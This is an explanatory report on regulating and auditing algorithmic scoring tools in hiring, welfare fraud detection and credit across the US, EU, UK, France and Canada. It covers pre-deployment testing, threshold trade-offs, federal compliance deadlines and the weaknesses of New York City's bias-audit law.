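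Some states have gone further, though not as far as they first intended. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither version binds Colorado employers at the end of 2026. It relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review, and the state's attorney general will enforce it.

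California has two sets of rules that can apply to hiring tools. Its civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that employment discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Its privacy agency has separate rules for tools that replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring. From 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people about such a tool before using it, explain its role on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. These privacy rules don't apply if a recruiter gives each score real scrutiny, but the civil-rights regulations still do.

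Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so a company that ignores California's rules because of the order is taking a considerable risk.

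### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute. Instead, the government asks existing regulators to apply common principles, such as fairness and transparency, under their current powers. It set out this approach in a 2023 policy paper. The Financial Conduct Authority therefore deals with lenders' tools, and the medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, comes closest to a general authority, because nearly every tool that scores people uses personal data. It can demand information, inspect how an organisation processes data, order changes and impose fines. It covers public bodies and businesses, including many suppliers. But it assesses whether an organisation has used personal data lawfully and fairly, and a tool can meet that standard even if its predictions are poor.

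The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened one of the rules that the ICO enforces. Organisations now have more freedom to take significant decisions by purely automated means, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them contest them and reach a human. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. They probably do not cover the requests that DWP's advances model flags, because staff review the evidence and decide. Claimants' protection then depends largely on how carefully staff do this, which an outsider cannot judge from a policy document.

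The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law. It can investigate an organisation and require a plan to put things right, but it cannot issue fines. A tool like DWP's also falls under the National Audit Office, which examines departments' spending and reports to Parliament, and the IMA, if the complaint concerns EU citizens' rights. None of these bodies has to approve the threshold before the department starts flagging people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a new regulator.

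### Between the provider and the deployer

A tool's errors often result from decisions by both its supplier and its customer. The supplier chooses the training data and suggests a threshold for flagging claims, and the customer accepts that threshold and applies it to a different population. Each can blame the other with some justification, because the supplier does not see what happens to the flagged claims and the customer does not see how the model works.

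The AI Act deals with this by giving the provider most of the design duties and the deployer the duties of use, such as following instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The amendment requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty to disclose failure modes is useful because they are what a supplier's sales staff are least likely to volunteer.

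However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A personnel manager might, for example, ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank a hundred CVs. If the chatbot's terms forbid such use, the employer may become the legal provider of a high-risk hiring system, with duties to document data and test accuracy that it has no practical means of meeting. The chatbot's developer can decline to help. An authority could still fine the employer and stop the use, which would protect later applicants, but nobody would learn much about why the chatbot ranked people as it did.

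Courts have begun to move some of the responsibility back to providers. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred rejections from employers that used its platform. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a larger group. The 2025 ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated.

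In the UK, the labels in a contract can also obscure who is responsible. Data-protection law puts most duties on a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which acts on instructions. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some called themselves processors although they were reusing applicants' data for their own purposes. An investigator should therefore ask who chose the data, the threshold and the response to a flag before reading what the contract calls each party, and should list both parties if they made those choices together.

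### One hiring tool in three cities

A hypothetical retailer hires shop managers in New York, Paris and London. It uses a tool, bought from a Californian supplier, that scores each CV for likely job performance, rejects everyone below a threshold and passes the rest to a recruiter. The supplier started selling this version in Europe in 2026 and did not build it on a general-purpose model. The table shows who could check what in December 2026.

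| Question | New York | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tool before sale? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who handles discrimination? | EEOC, state and city agencies | Défenseur des droits, labour inspectors | EHRC |
| Who handles personal data and automatic rejection? | No general authority | CNIL or another EU lead authority | ICO |
| Who enforces AI-specific hiring duties? | City consumer and worker agency | CNIL under a plan not yet in force | Nobody |
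| Who checks that scores predict performance? | Nobody routinely | Labour inspectors or courts, if someone raises it | Nobody routinely |

In New York City, a rejected job applicant could take a complaint to several authorities. The EEOC, the state's Division of Human Rights and the city's Commission on Human Rights all handle employment discrimination. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit covering only sex and race or ethnicity. A 58-year-old who suspects age bias must therefore go to one of the discrimination agencies or to court. The supplier is based in California, but that state's privacy rules are of little help because they protect California residents.

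The larger gap in New York concerns whether the tool works at all. Under federal discrimination law, an employer must justify a selection method once someone shows that it disadvantages a protected group. If the score is close to random and rejects every group at the same rate, the employer may never have to justify it. The FTC could act if the supplier had advertised an accuracy it could not support, but a supplier that promised little would be safe, even though its tool would be no better for applicants.

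More law applies in Paris, but France has not finished naming the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. A September 2025 draft by the French consumer-protection and enterprise directorates, DGCCRF and DGE (2025), assigned employment systems to the CNIL. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis by the research site AI-Regulation.com, reported in January 2026 that the government had since withdrawn the provisions naming authorities from the bill it sent to parliament. The Future of Life Institute still listed the French arrangement as a proposal in June. The CNIL can therefore question the retailer under the GDPR today, but its planned role under the AI Act awaits legislation. Even after December 2027, the high-risk duties might not apply to the tool, because the supplier has already put this version on the market.

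French labour law is stricter on the point that New York's rules don't cover. Employers must tell candidates in advance about the methods they use to assess them, and those methods must be relevant to their purpose. Employers must also inform the works council before introducing recruitment methods. If the council asks for evidence that the score predicts performance, it could prompt a check that no regulator has scheduled. A discrimination complaint can go to the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman. The law firm Bird & Bird lists the ombudsman, the CNIL and the DGCCRF as the country's fundamental-rights bodies under the AI Act.

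In London, the ICO could examine the automatic rejections, and the EHRC or an employment tribunal could deal with discrimination. Both regulators might take an interest in a tool that gave lower scores to women with career breaks, the ICO because the processing was unfair and the EHRC because it disadvantaged women. An applicant cannot easily tell which body to approach. The tribunal may be the better choice for the applicant because it can award compensation, but it will not examine the tool's effect on other people unless the case requires it.

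All three offices use the same software, so a fault that the ICO found in London would probably exist in New York and Paris too. No general rule requires the supplier or the ICO to tell the American agencies. The retailer is the only organisation that runs all three offices and would hear about the fault, but it would have reason to keep quiet.

### Sector regulators or a general authority

Most European governments rely on existing regulators to enforce the EU AI Act. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 30 European countries and classed two-thirds as spreading enforcement across existing sector bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found a similar reliance on existing institutions in the 14 national plans then available.

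The case for giving this job to existing regulators is strong where they already license and inspect. A bank supervisor knows what default rate is normal and can compare one lender's model with another's. A medicines agency knows which missed diagnoses kill people. Companies also know which regulator to contact. The analysis of the French plan mentions this advantage, since the plan creates no new authority. A general AI regulator would have to learn all this, and might check only paperwork because it could not judge the tools themselves.

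The arrangement works badly for tools that do not fit a sector. Hiring takes place in every industry, so no industry regulator is responsible for it. Even in a heavily regulated field like healthcare, a tool can fail to fit the existing definitions. ImpactPro, the tool that chose patients for extra care, did not diagnose anyone, so it fit poorly under the rules on medical devices. New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company that owned it after outside researchers reported in 2019 that the tool, already in wide use, underestimated the needs of Black patients.

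Dividing oversight among several authorities also creates overlaps. The French plan names 17 authorities, and the consumer directorate and the audiovisual regulator would share responsibility for almost all of their AI uses with at least one other body. Even experts sometimes disagree about which arrangement a country has chosen, so a rejected job applicant is unlikely to work out which authority is responsible. Cabas Arráiz classes the Netherlands as centralised under its data-protection authority, while the Future of Life Institute describes a draft Dutch law with ten sectoral authorities.

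On balance, the evidence favours sector regulators for medicine and credit, and a general authority for hiring, public benefits and any other area without its own regulator. The two can coexist if one body must take every case that no other body accepts. The AI Act goes partway by requiring each country with several market surveillance authorities to name a single point of contact, but a contact point that only forwards complaints would not be enough. In the UK, the ICO partly fills this role for wrongs that involve personal data. The United States has no federal equivalent.

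France's draft sensibly addresses the worry about expertise by proposing that all 17 authorities share a pool of specialists from the national cybersecurity agency and a government centre that studies digital platforms. A labour or consumer inspector could then ask one of these specialists to test a model, without each authority having to recruit its own team.

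## Checking a tool before it is put to use

Before an office acts on a tool's scores, it can respond to errors by changing the threshold, asking the supplier for a better model or dropping the project. If it finds errors only once the tool is in use, they have already affected people.

### The decision and the local test

The invented welfare office should start by writing down what it will do differently because of a score. It can test a plan such as "ask the 5,000 highest-scoring claimants for payslips before paying them" and compare it with other uses of the same staff time, but "detect fraud" is too vague to test. Suppose experienced caseworkers find 700 frauds when they pick 5,000 files by eye, and the tool finds 1,000. The tool's benefit is the 300 extra frauds detected, and the office can ask whether that justifies the price.

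The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compared existing methods with software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials retired the software in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on those methods enough to justify the extra cost.

The office then needs to test the tool on its own claims. It can use old ones, but it knows the truth only about those that someone investigated. If it counts the rest as honest, a tool that detects the kinds of fraud caseworkers have always missed will appear to make mistakes, and a tool that flags the same kinds of claims they do will score very well.

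Investigating a random sample avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large because only 2% of claims are fraudulent. A sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20 frauds. If the tool flagged ten of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. With 5,000 claims and about 100 frauds, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. But that many random investigations would take a lot of work and burden honest people too. The office can investigate fewer claims if it samples high-scoring ones more heavily and corrects for this in the results. It should also use claims more recent than those the supplier used to build the tool. The most realistic test is to score new claims for a few months while staff work without seeing the scores.

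### Choosing the threshold

The table shows what the invented tool would do with the same 100,000 claims at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1,500 | 600 | 1,400 | 900 | 40% |
| Current | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Lower | 12,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 10,600 | 12% |

Each step down in the threshold catches 400 more frauds, but the second step wrongly flags more people than the first. Going from the higher threshold to the current one wrongly flags 3,100 more people, about eight for each extra fraud caught. Going from the current threshold to the lower one wrongly flags another 6,600, or more than 16 for each extra fraud.

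Suppose that stopping a fraud saves £1,500 and checking a claim costs £60 in staff time. Moving from the current threshold to the lower one would save £600,000 and cost £420,000 for 7,000 more checks. The net saving of £180,000 is about £27 for each additional honest person flagged, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a wrongful check costs an honest claimant less than that in late rent, lost time and worry. The same calculation for moving from the higher threshold to the current one gives about £126. If the harm lies between those two figures, the current threshold is the best of the three. A one-day delay might well cost a claimant less than £27, but a six-week freeze would almost always cost more than £126.

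The office keeps the savings and pays the staff, while claimants bear the harm from wrongful checks. A manager who looks only at the office's budget would therefore choose the lower threshold and record a gain of £180,000. Whoever sets the threshold should have to put a written figure on the harm a wrongful check does to a claimant, so that someone else can dispute it.

### Errors by group, review and appeal

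Suppose 20,000 of the claimants are under 25, and that fraud is as common among them as among everyone else. At the current threshold, the tool wrongly flags 1,600 of the 19,600 honest young claimants, or 8%, and 2,400 of the 78,400 honest older ones, or 3%. The overall rate of 4% doesn't show this difference. The office should look for the cause. Perhaps the tool counts frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, and young people move more often. The office could remove that input and test again, though the tool might then catch slightly less fraud. A separate threshold for each age group might also make the rates more equal, but in some places that would be unlawful discrimination.

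If fraud were more common among the young, no adjustment could make every error rate equal. Even if the tool caught the same share of fraud in both groups and wrongly flagged the same share of honest people, its flags would be correct more often for the young. The office has to decide in advance which gap matters most. For a tool that delays payments, the best choice is probably the gap in the share of honest people wrongly flagged, because they are the ones harmed by the delay.

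Human review also needs planning. If a proper review takes an hour, three full-time staff need about a year to review 5,000 flags. A single reviewer with the same deadline would have about 20 minutes for each. Before launch, the office can test reviewers on files with known answers, flagging some at random, to see whether a flag makes them reject more honest claims. Financial regulators have begun to doubt human review as a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international coordinating body, thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to have a human in the loop.

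The appeal route has to work from the first day. The letter to claimants should list the evidence that would clear them. The office also has to decide whether to keep paying claimants while they appeal, which may affect honest claimants more than any improvement in the model.

The person who approves the tool should set the conditions before seeing the results. They might require the tool to have a precision of at least 15% on local claims and to wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest people in any age group. The invented tool meets the first condition but not the second. The office can then send it back to the supplier, run a small pilot with extra safeguards, or give up on it.

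### The rules for US federal agencies

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires federal agencies to take most of these steps for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including determining eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud against government services, screening applicants for federal jobs, assessing patients' risks and predicting reoffending.

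A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The definition covers actions as well as decisions, so a fraud score that is the main reason for opening an investigation counts as a principal basis for that action, even if staff review every case. OMB considers no model too simple to count as AI, but it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, such as a checklist whose weights a committee chose. The minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

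Agencies must follow seven practices for each high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Without access to the model, it may query the service or have the vendor run the test |
| Impact assessment | Record purpose, benefit, data, effects on rights, costs and plans for reassessment | No numerical pass mark |
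| Monitoring | Look for declining performance and unlawful effects after launch | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the tool | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use | A fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate", and an existing process will do |
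| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they send in | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment is the most demanding of these. The agency must compare the tool's expected benefit with its existing process, and a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must look for gaps. A named official then signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can object but cannot block the tool. An agency could record a precision of 2.4%, judge that appropriate and still deploy the tool.

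Agencies also get little help with assessing privacy. GAO judged in March 2026 that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified: workforce skills and scaling up AI with privacy protections. GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026) notes that the guidance does not explain how to assess an AI system's privacy risks. Agencies can therefore fill in the privacy part of an impact assessment without a common method, which makes their answers hard to compare.

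Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice. The officer must find in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots that the officer has certified are exempt from the minimum practices, but the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

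Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, with its justification, or state that they have none. They must do the same when they determine that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. OMB does not require them to publish the impact assessments or the test results. The public can therefore find out that an agency skipped a test, but not how a tool performed in the tests the agency ran.

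### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document these practices or stop using tools that did not comply. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the replies with the agencies' inventories.

The Labor Department said it had adopted every practice and had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The VA completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review and monitoring plans still in development. The State Department retired one use, and its entries for the other two gave no information about an established appeal process.

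Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, which means the tools no longer need an impact assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and its remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That decision may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an outsider cannot tell from the new label whether the agency looked closely at how people use the tool.

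The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Some of them may have done the work without publishing it, and Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But the group includes departments whose tools can do the most harm, such as Homeland Security, which uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs its agents take in the field. Agencies had also already been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

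FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not classify as high-impact. The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can more easily reclassify a tool or leave a field blank than justify a waiver in public.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for the main check on a high-risk system, which takes place before sale. In this conformity assessment, the provider establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The assessment procedure depends on the type of system.

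For hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, education, policing and most other listed uses, the provider does its own assessment. It verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

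Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, may need an outside assessment. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must do it, or the market surveillance authority if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority. AI in regulated products is assessed under the rules for the product, so if diagnostic software already needs a notified body under medical-device law, its AI is checked in the same procedure.

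A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes it planned and documented in the original assessment. It could therefore include regular retraining among those planned changes.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, so a welfare office can compare that figure with the result of its own test. The Act also requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score consumers, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. None of these duties applies until the high-risk rules take effect, which has been postponed.

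### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, asks federal departments to score as well as describe systems that make or support administrative decisions. The department answers roughly a hundred questions, and its answers about the decision, the people affected, the data and the algorithm add risk points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the tool in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

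The requirements are stricter at higher levels. At Levels I and II the tool may decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. From Level II upwards the department must get a review from an outside expert and publish it or a summary. A Level III tool needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV tool from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. Departments must also publish the completed assessment.

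A weakness of this system is that other safeguards can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation can deduct 15% from its risk score. A benefits tool with a raw score of 54% would then fall to about 46%, from Level III to Level II, where the requirement no longer applies. The consultation and documentation that earn those points are useful, but they are a poor substitute for someone who can overrule a wrong flag.

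The score also mostly reflects how much is at stake and which precautions the department has taken, so a tool with 20% precision could receive the same score as one with 95%. Canada also requires testing before launch, and readers need those results alongside the score. Even so, published answers to fixed questions give outsiders more to challenge than the American summaries do.

### Buying as a point of control

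A customer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. It can demand access for testing, error counts for each group and notice before the model changes, and it can decline to sign if the supplier refuses. After signing, it may have to pay for each of these or go without.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration. It chose the cases for variety, so they do not show how common each problem is. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. The terms of that contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the award. VA officials buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for comparing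 bids because they had too few technical experts.

FEMA also bought a model that estimates storm and flood damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but did not record the problem in the file, so other FEMA staff using the same contract could not have learned of it there. FEMA renewed the service for another 12 months. Homeland Security told GAO in February 2026 that it had since retired the tool.

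Early contracts left the Pentagon's Maven programme, which finds possible targets in imagery, unable to hold vendors to account. It improved its buying by giving small contracts to several vendors and testing their products before making larger purchases. A state welfare department could likewise test two fraud tools on a few thousand old claims before committing to a larger purchase. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons, and all four agreed to start requiring it.

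OMB's guidance on testing bought tools is not entirely consistent. OMB's separate memorandum on buying AI, as GAO describes it, advises agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot see. But M-25-21 lets an agency without access to a model send evaluation data to the vendor and accept the results the vendor returns, which the vendor could manipulate. It would be safer for the agency to send the test cases through the live service without the answers and score the results itself.

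Businesses have similar trouble finding out how the tools they buy work. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey that the Bank of England ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, and that 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on adopting them. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI that firms reported. Among the systems that firms classed as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024, though part of that rise may be due to differences in which firms responded.

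A supplier's knowledge of its product may make up for what a bank cannot see, but the bank then needs a contract that gives it the supplier's evidence. The Bank of England (2026) heard at industry roundtables that contract negotiations were slow because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules that financial firms must follow. Several participants suggested that the Bank of England bring suppliers and financial firms together to agree minimum standards. This would especially help small lenders, which cannot insist on their own terms with a large technology company.

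### Self-assessment

American agencies, most EU providers and Canadian departments all judge the tools they themselves want to use or sell, and there are good reasons for this. VA leaders told GAO that some contracts already take two years to award. Outside approval could add months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. Insiders also know things an outsider would miss, such as a month when a computer fault caused staff to reject hundreds of honest claims. Few outside bodies have experience certifying hiring or benefits software, and the EU's legislators cited certifiers' limited experience beyond product safety as a reason to restrict outside assessment, at least at first.

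A team that checks its own tool has a conflict of interest even if it is honest. After a year of work on the tool, the team will tend to make individually defensible judgements in its favour, such as choosing a favourable comparison, treating a gap between age groups as minor and giving little weight to a claimant's lost week.

Self-assessment is acceptable for most tools if an outsider can repeat it later. The organisation would have to set its conditions before the test, keep the test data, and publish how many people the tool correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly cleared and wrongly cleared, overall and by group. Tools that can stop someone's income or keep them in jail should have an outside examination before launch, even if this delays the launch. For American agencies, the easiest improvement would be to publish the impact assessments they already have to write, with redactions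 where security requires them.

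## Commissioning and judging an independent audit

In a third-party audit, someone who neither builds nor uses a tool examines it against stated criteria. The client determines much of what the audit can reveal, because the auditor normally answers the question in the contract using records the client provides. If the invented welfare office asks whether its fraud tool performs well, the auditor can truthfully report that the tool sorts 95% of claims correctly without mentioning the 4,000 honest people it flags.

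### What to settle in the contract

The table lists the main choices, each with one option that would leave the auditor little to find and another that would serve claimants better.

| Choice | Weak answer | Better answer for the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool perform well? | How many honest claimants does it flag, and in which groups? |
| Criteria | The auditor's judgement | At least 15% precision, and no more than 5% of honest people flagged in any age group |
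| Who picks and pays | The supplier hires a firm it knows | A public audit office picks the firm and bills the welfare office |
| Access | A demonstration by the supplier | The live scoring service, the documentation and the staff who use the tool |
| Data | Cases from the supplier | A random sample of recent claims that the auditor draws |
| Publication | A summary, if the office approves | Full error counts on a fixed date, whatever the result |
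| After a bad result | The office considers the findings | The office stops acting on flags within 30 days unless it fixes the fault |

The criteria are the conditions that the office set before launch, and an auditor with a proper sample would find that the tool fails the second condition for claimants under 25. But an audit with strict criteria is still of little use if the supplier picks the test cases or the office can hold back the report. The office should set the publication date before it sees a draft, when it doesn't yet know whether it will want a delay.

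The office also has to decide whether the auditor should look at its working methods. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which checks a deployed tool's results, from assurance, which also covers how people design, build and run the tool and can start before launch. They wrote interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people affected, along with a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They don't try to show that a better process causes better results. The welfare office should therefore pay for the error counts first, and then for interviews that might explain why the tool flags so many young people.

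### What New York City requires

New York City was the first government to require employers to get independent bias audits of their hiring software. It passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The statute and the city's rules, collected in *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), forbid employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They do not have to offer those candidates another way to apply.

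The law covers a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The invented retailer's New York office needs an audit because it rejects everyone below a threshold. A competitor could use the same software without an audit if it gave the score slightly less weight than the interview.

The auditor must calculate the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify doing so. The audit does not cover age, disability, or whether high scorers are good at the job.

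Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. One of the city's own examples of a valid audit concerns a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of the Asian women score above the median, compared with three-quarters of the Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking discrimination law. The example includes only 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, too few to conclude much about the tool.

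### Calculating the impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not establish whether an employer has discriminated.

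Applicants often decline to state their sex or race. If the example included another 40 applicants of unrecorded sex, 10 of whom advanced, the women's ratio would depend on the sex of those 40 people.

| The 40 applicants | Women advancing | Men advancing | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
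| All men | 40 of 100 | 60 of 140 | 0.93 |
| 10 successful men, 30 unsuccessful women | 40 of 130 | 60 of 110 | 0.56 |
| 10 successful women, 30 unsuccessful men | 50 of 110 | 50 of 130 | 1.00 |

In the last row, women have the highest selection rate, and the men have a ratio of 0.85. Local Law 144 uses the calculation in the first row. The auditor must disclose that this calculation leaves out 40 people but need not disclose that 10 of them advanced, so a reader of the published summary could not reconstruct this table.

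Chance also affects the ratio. Even if everyone had stated their sex, a 95% confidence interval for a ratio based on 100 men and 100 women would run from about 0.59 to 1.09. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, it would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.88. The city's rules do not require an interval. They allow artificial test data when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but do not define that phrase.

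Using the median causes a separate problem for tools that give scores. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants and 70 of them are men, then 7% of men and 3% of women advance, and the ratio at the threshold the employer uses is 0.43. The law allows an auditor who knows that threshold to report both figures, but it doesn't require auditors to ask for the threshold.

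### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection and employers post their audits in different places. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and job position separately.

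The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The gap doesn't measure lawbreaking, because some of that software only stores applications and some of the companies may not use it for jobs in New York.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how this could affect the impact ratios in audits that reported the number of unknown applicants. If all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, and either all or none of them had advanced, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this scenario is unlikely. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure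 is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors interpreted the comparison group in different ways, so a 0.85 from one firm may not mean the same as a 0.85 from another.

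Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. But the city lets an employer rely on an audit that pools its records with those of other employers, and the pool can mix different jobs. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job, with women at a disadvantage for warehouse jobs and men for office jobs. When the jobs are pooled, men and women advance at the same rate, so the ratio is 1.0. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that a Stanford study has since found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

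Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's pooled data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue's tools with many identical figures, and judged that the results probably came from the same underlying analyses. This may be lawful, but it means that a person turned down by Pfizer might be reading results based largely on JetBlue's applicants.

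Another 16% of the reports used test data, meaning any data other than records of real use. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither result is clearly connected to how the tool treats real applicants. For the remaining 9%, the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

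Many reports also left out basic facts. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. They could not identify the job for 62%, though the law does not require that information. They had 25 reports for 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's report, which undermines the purpose of a yearly audit.

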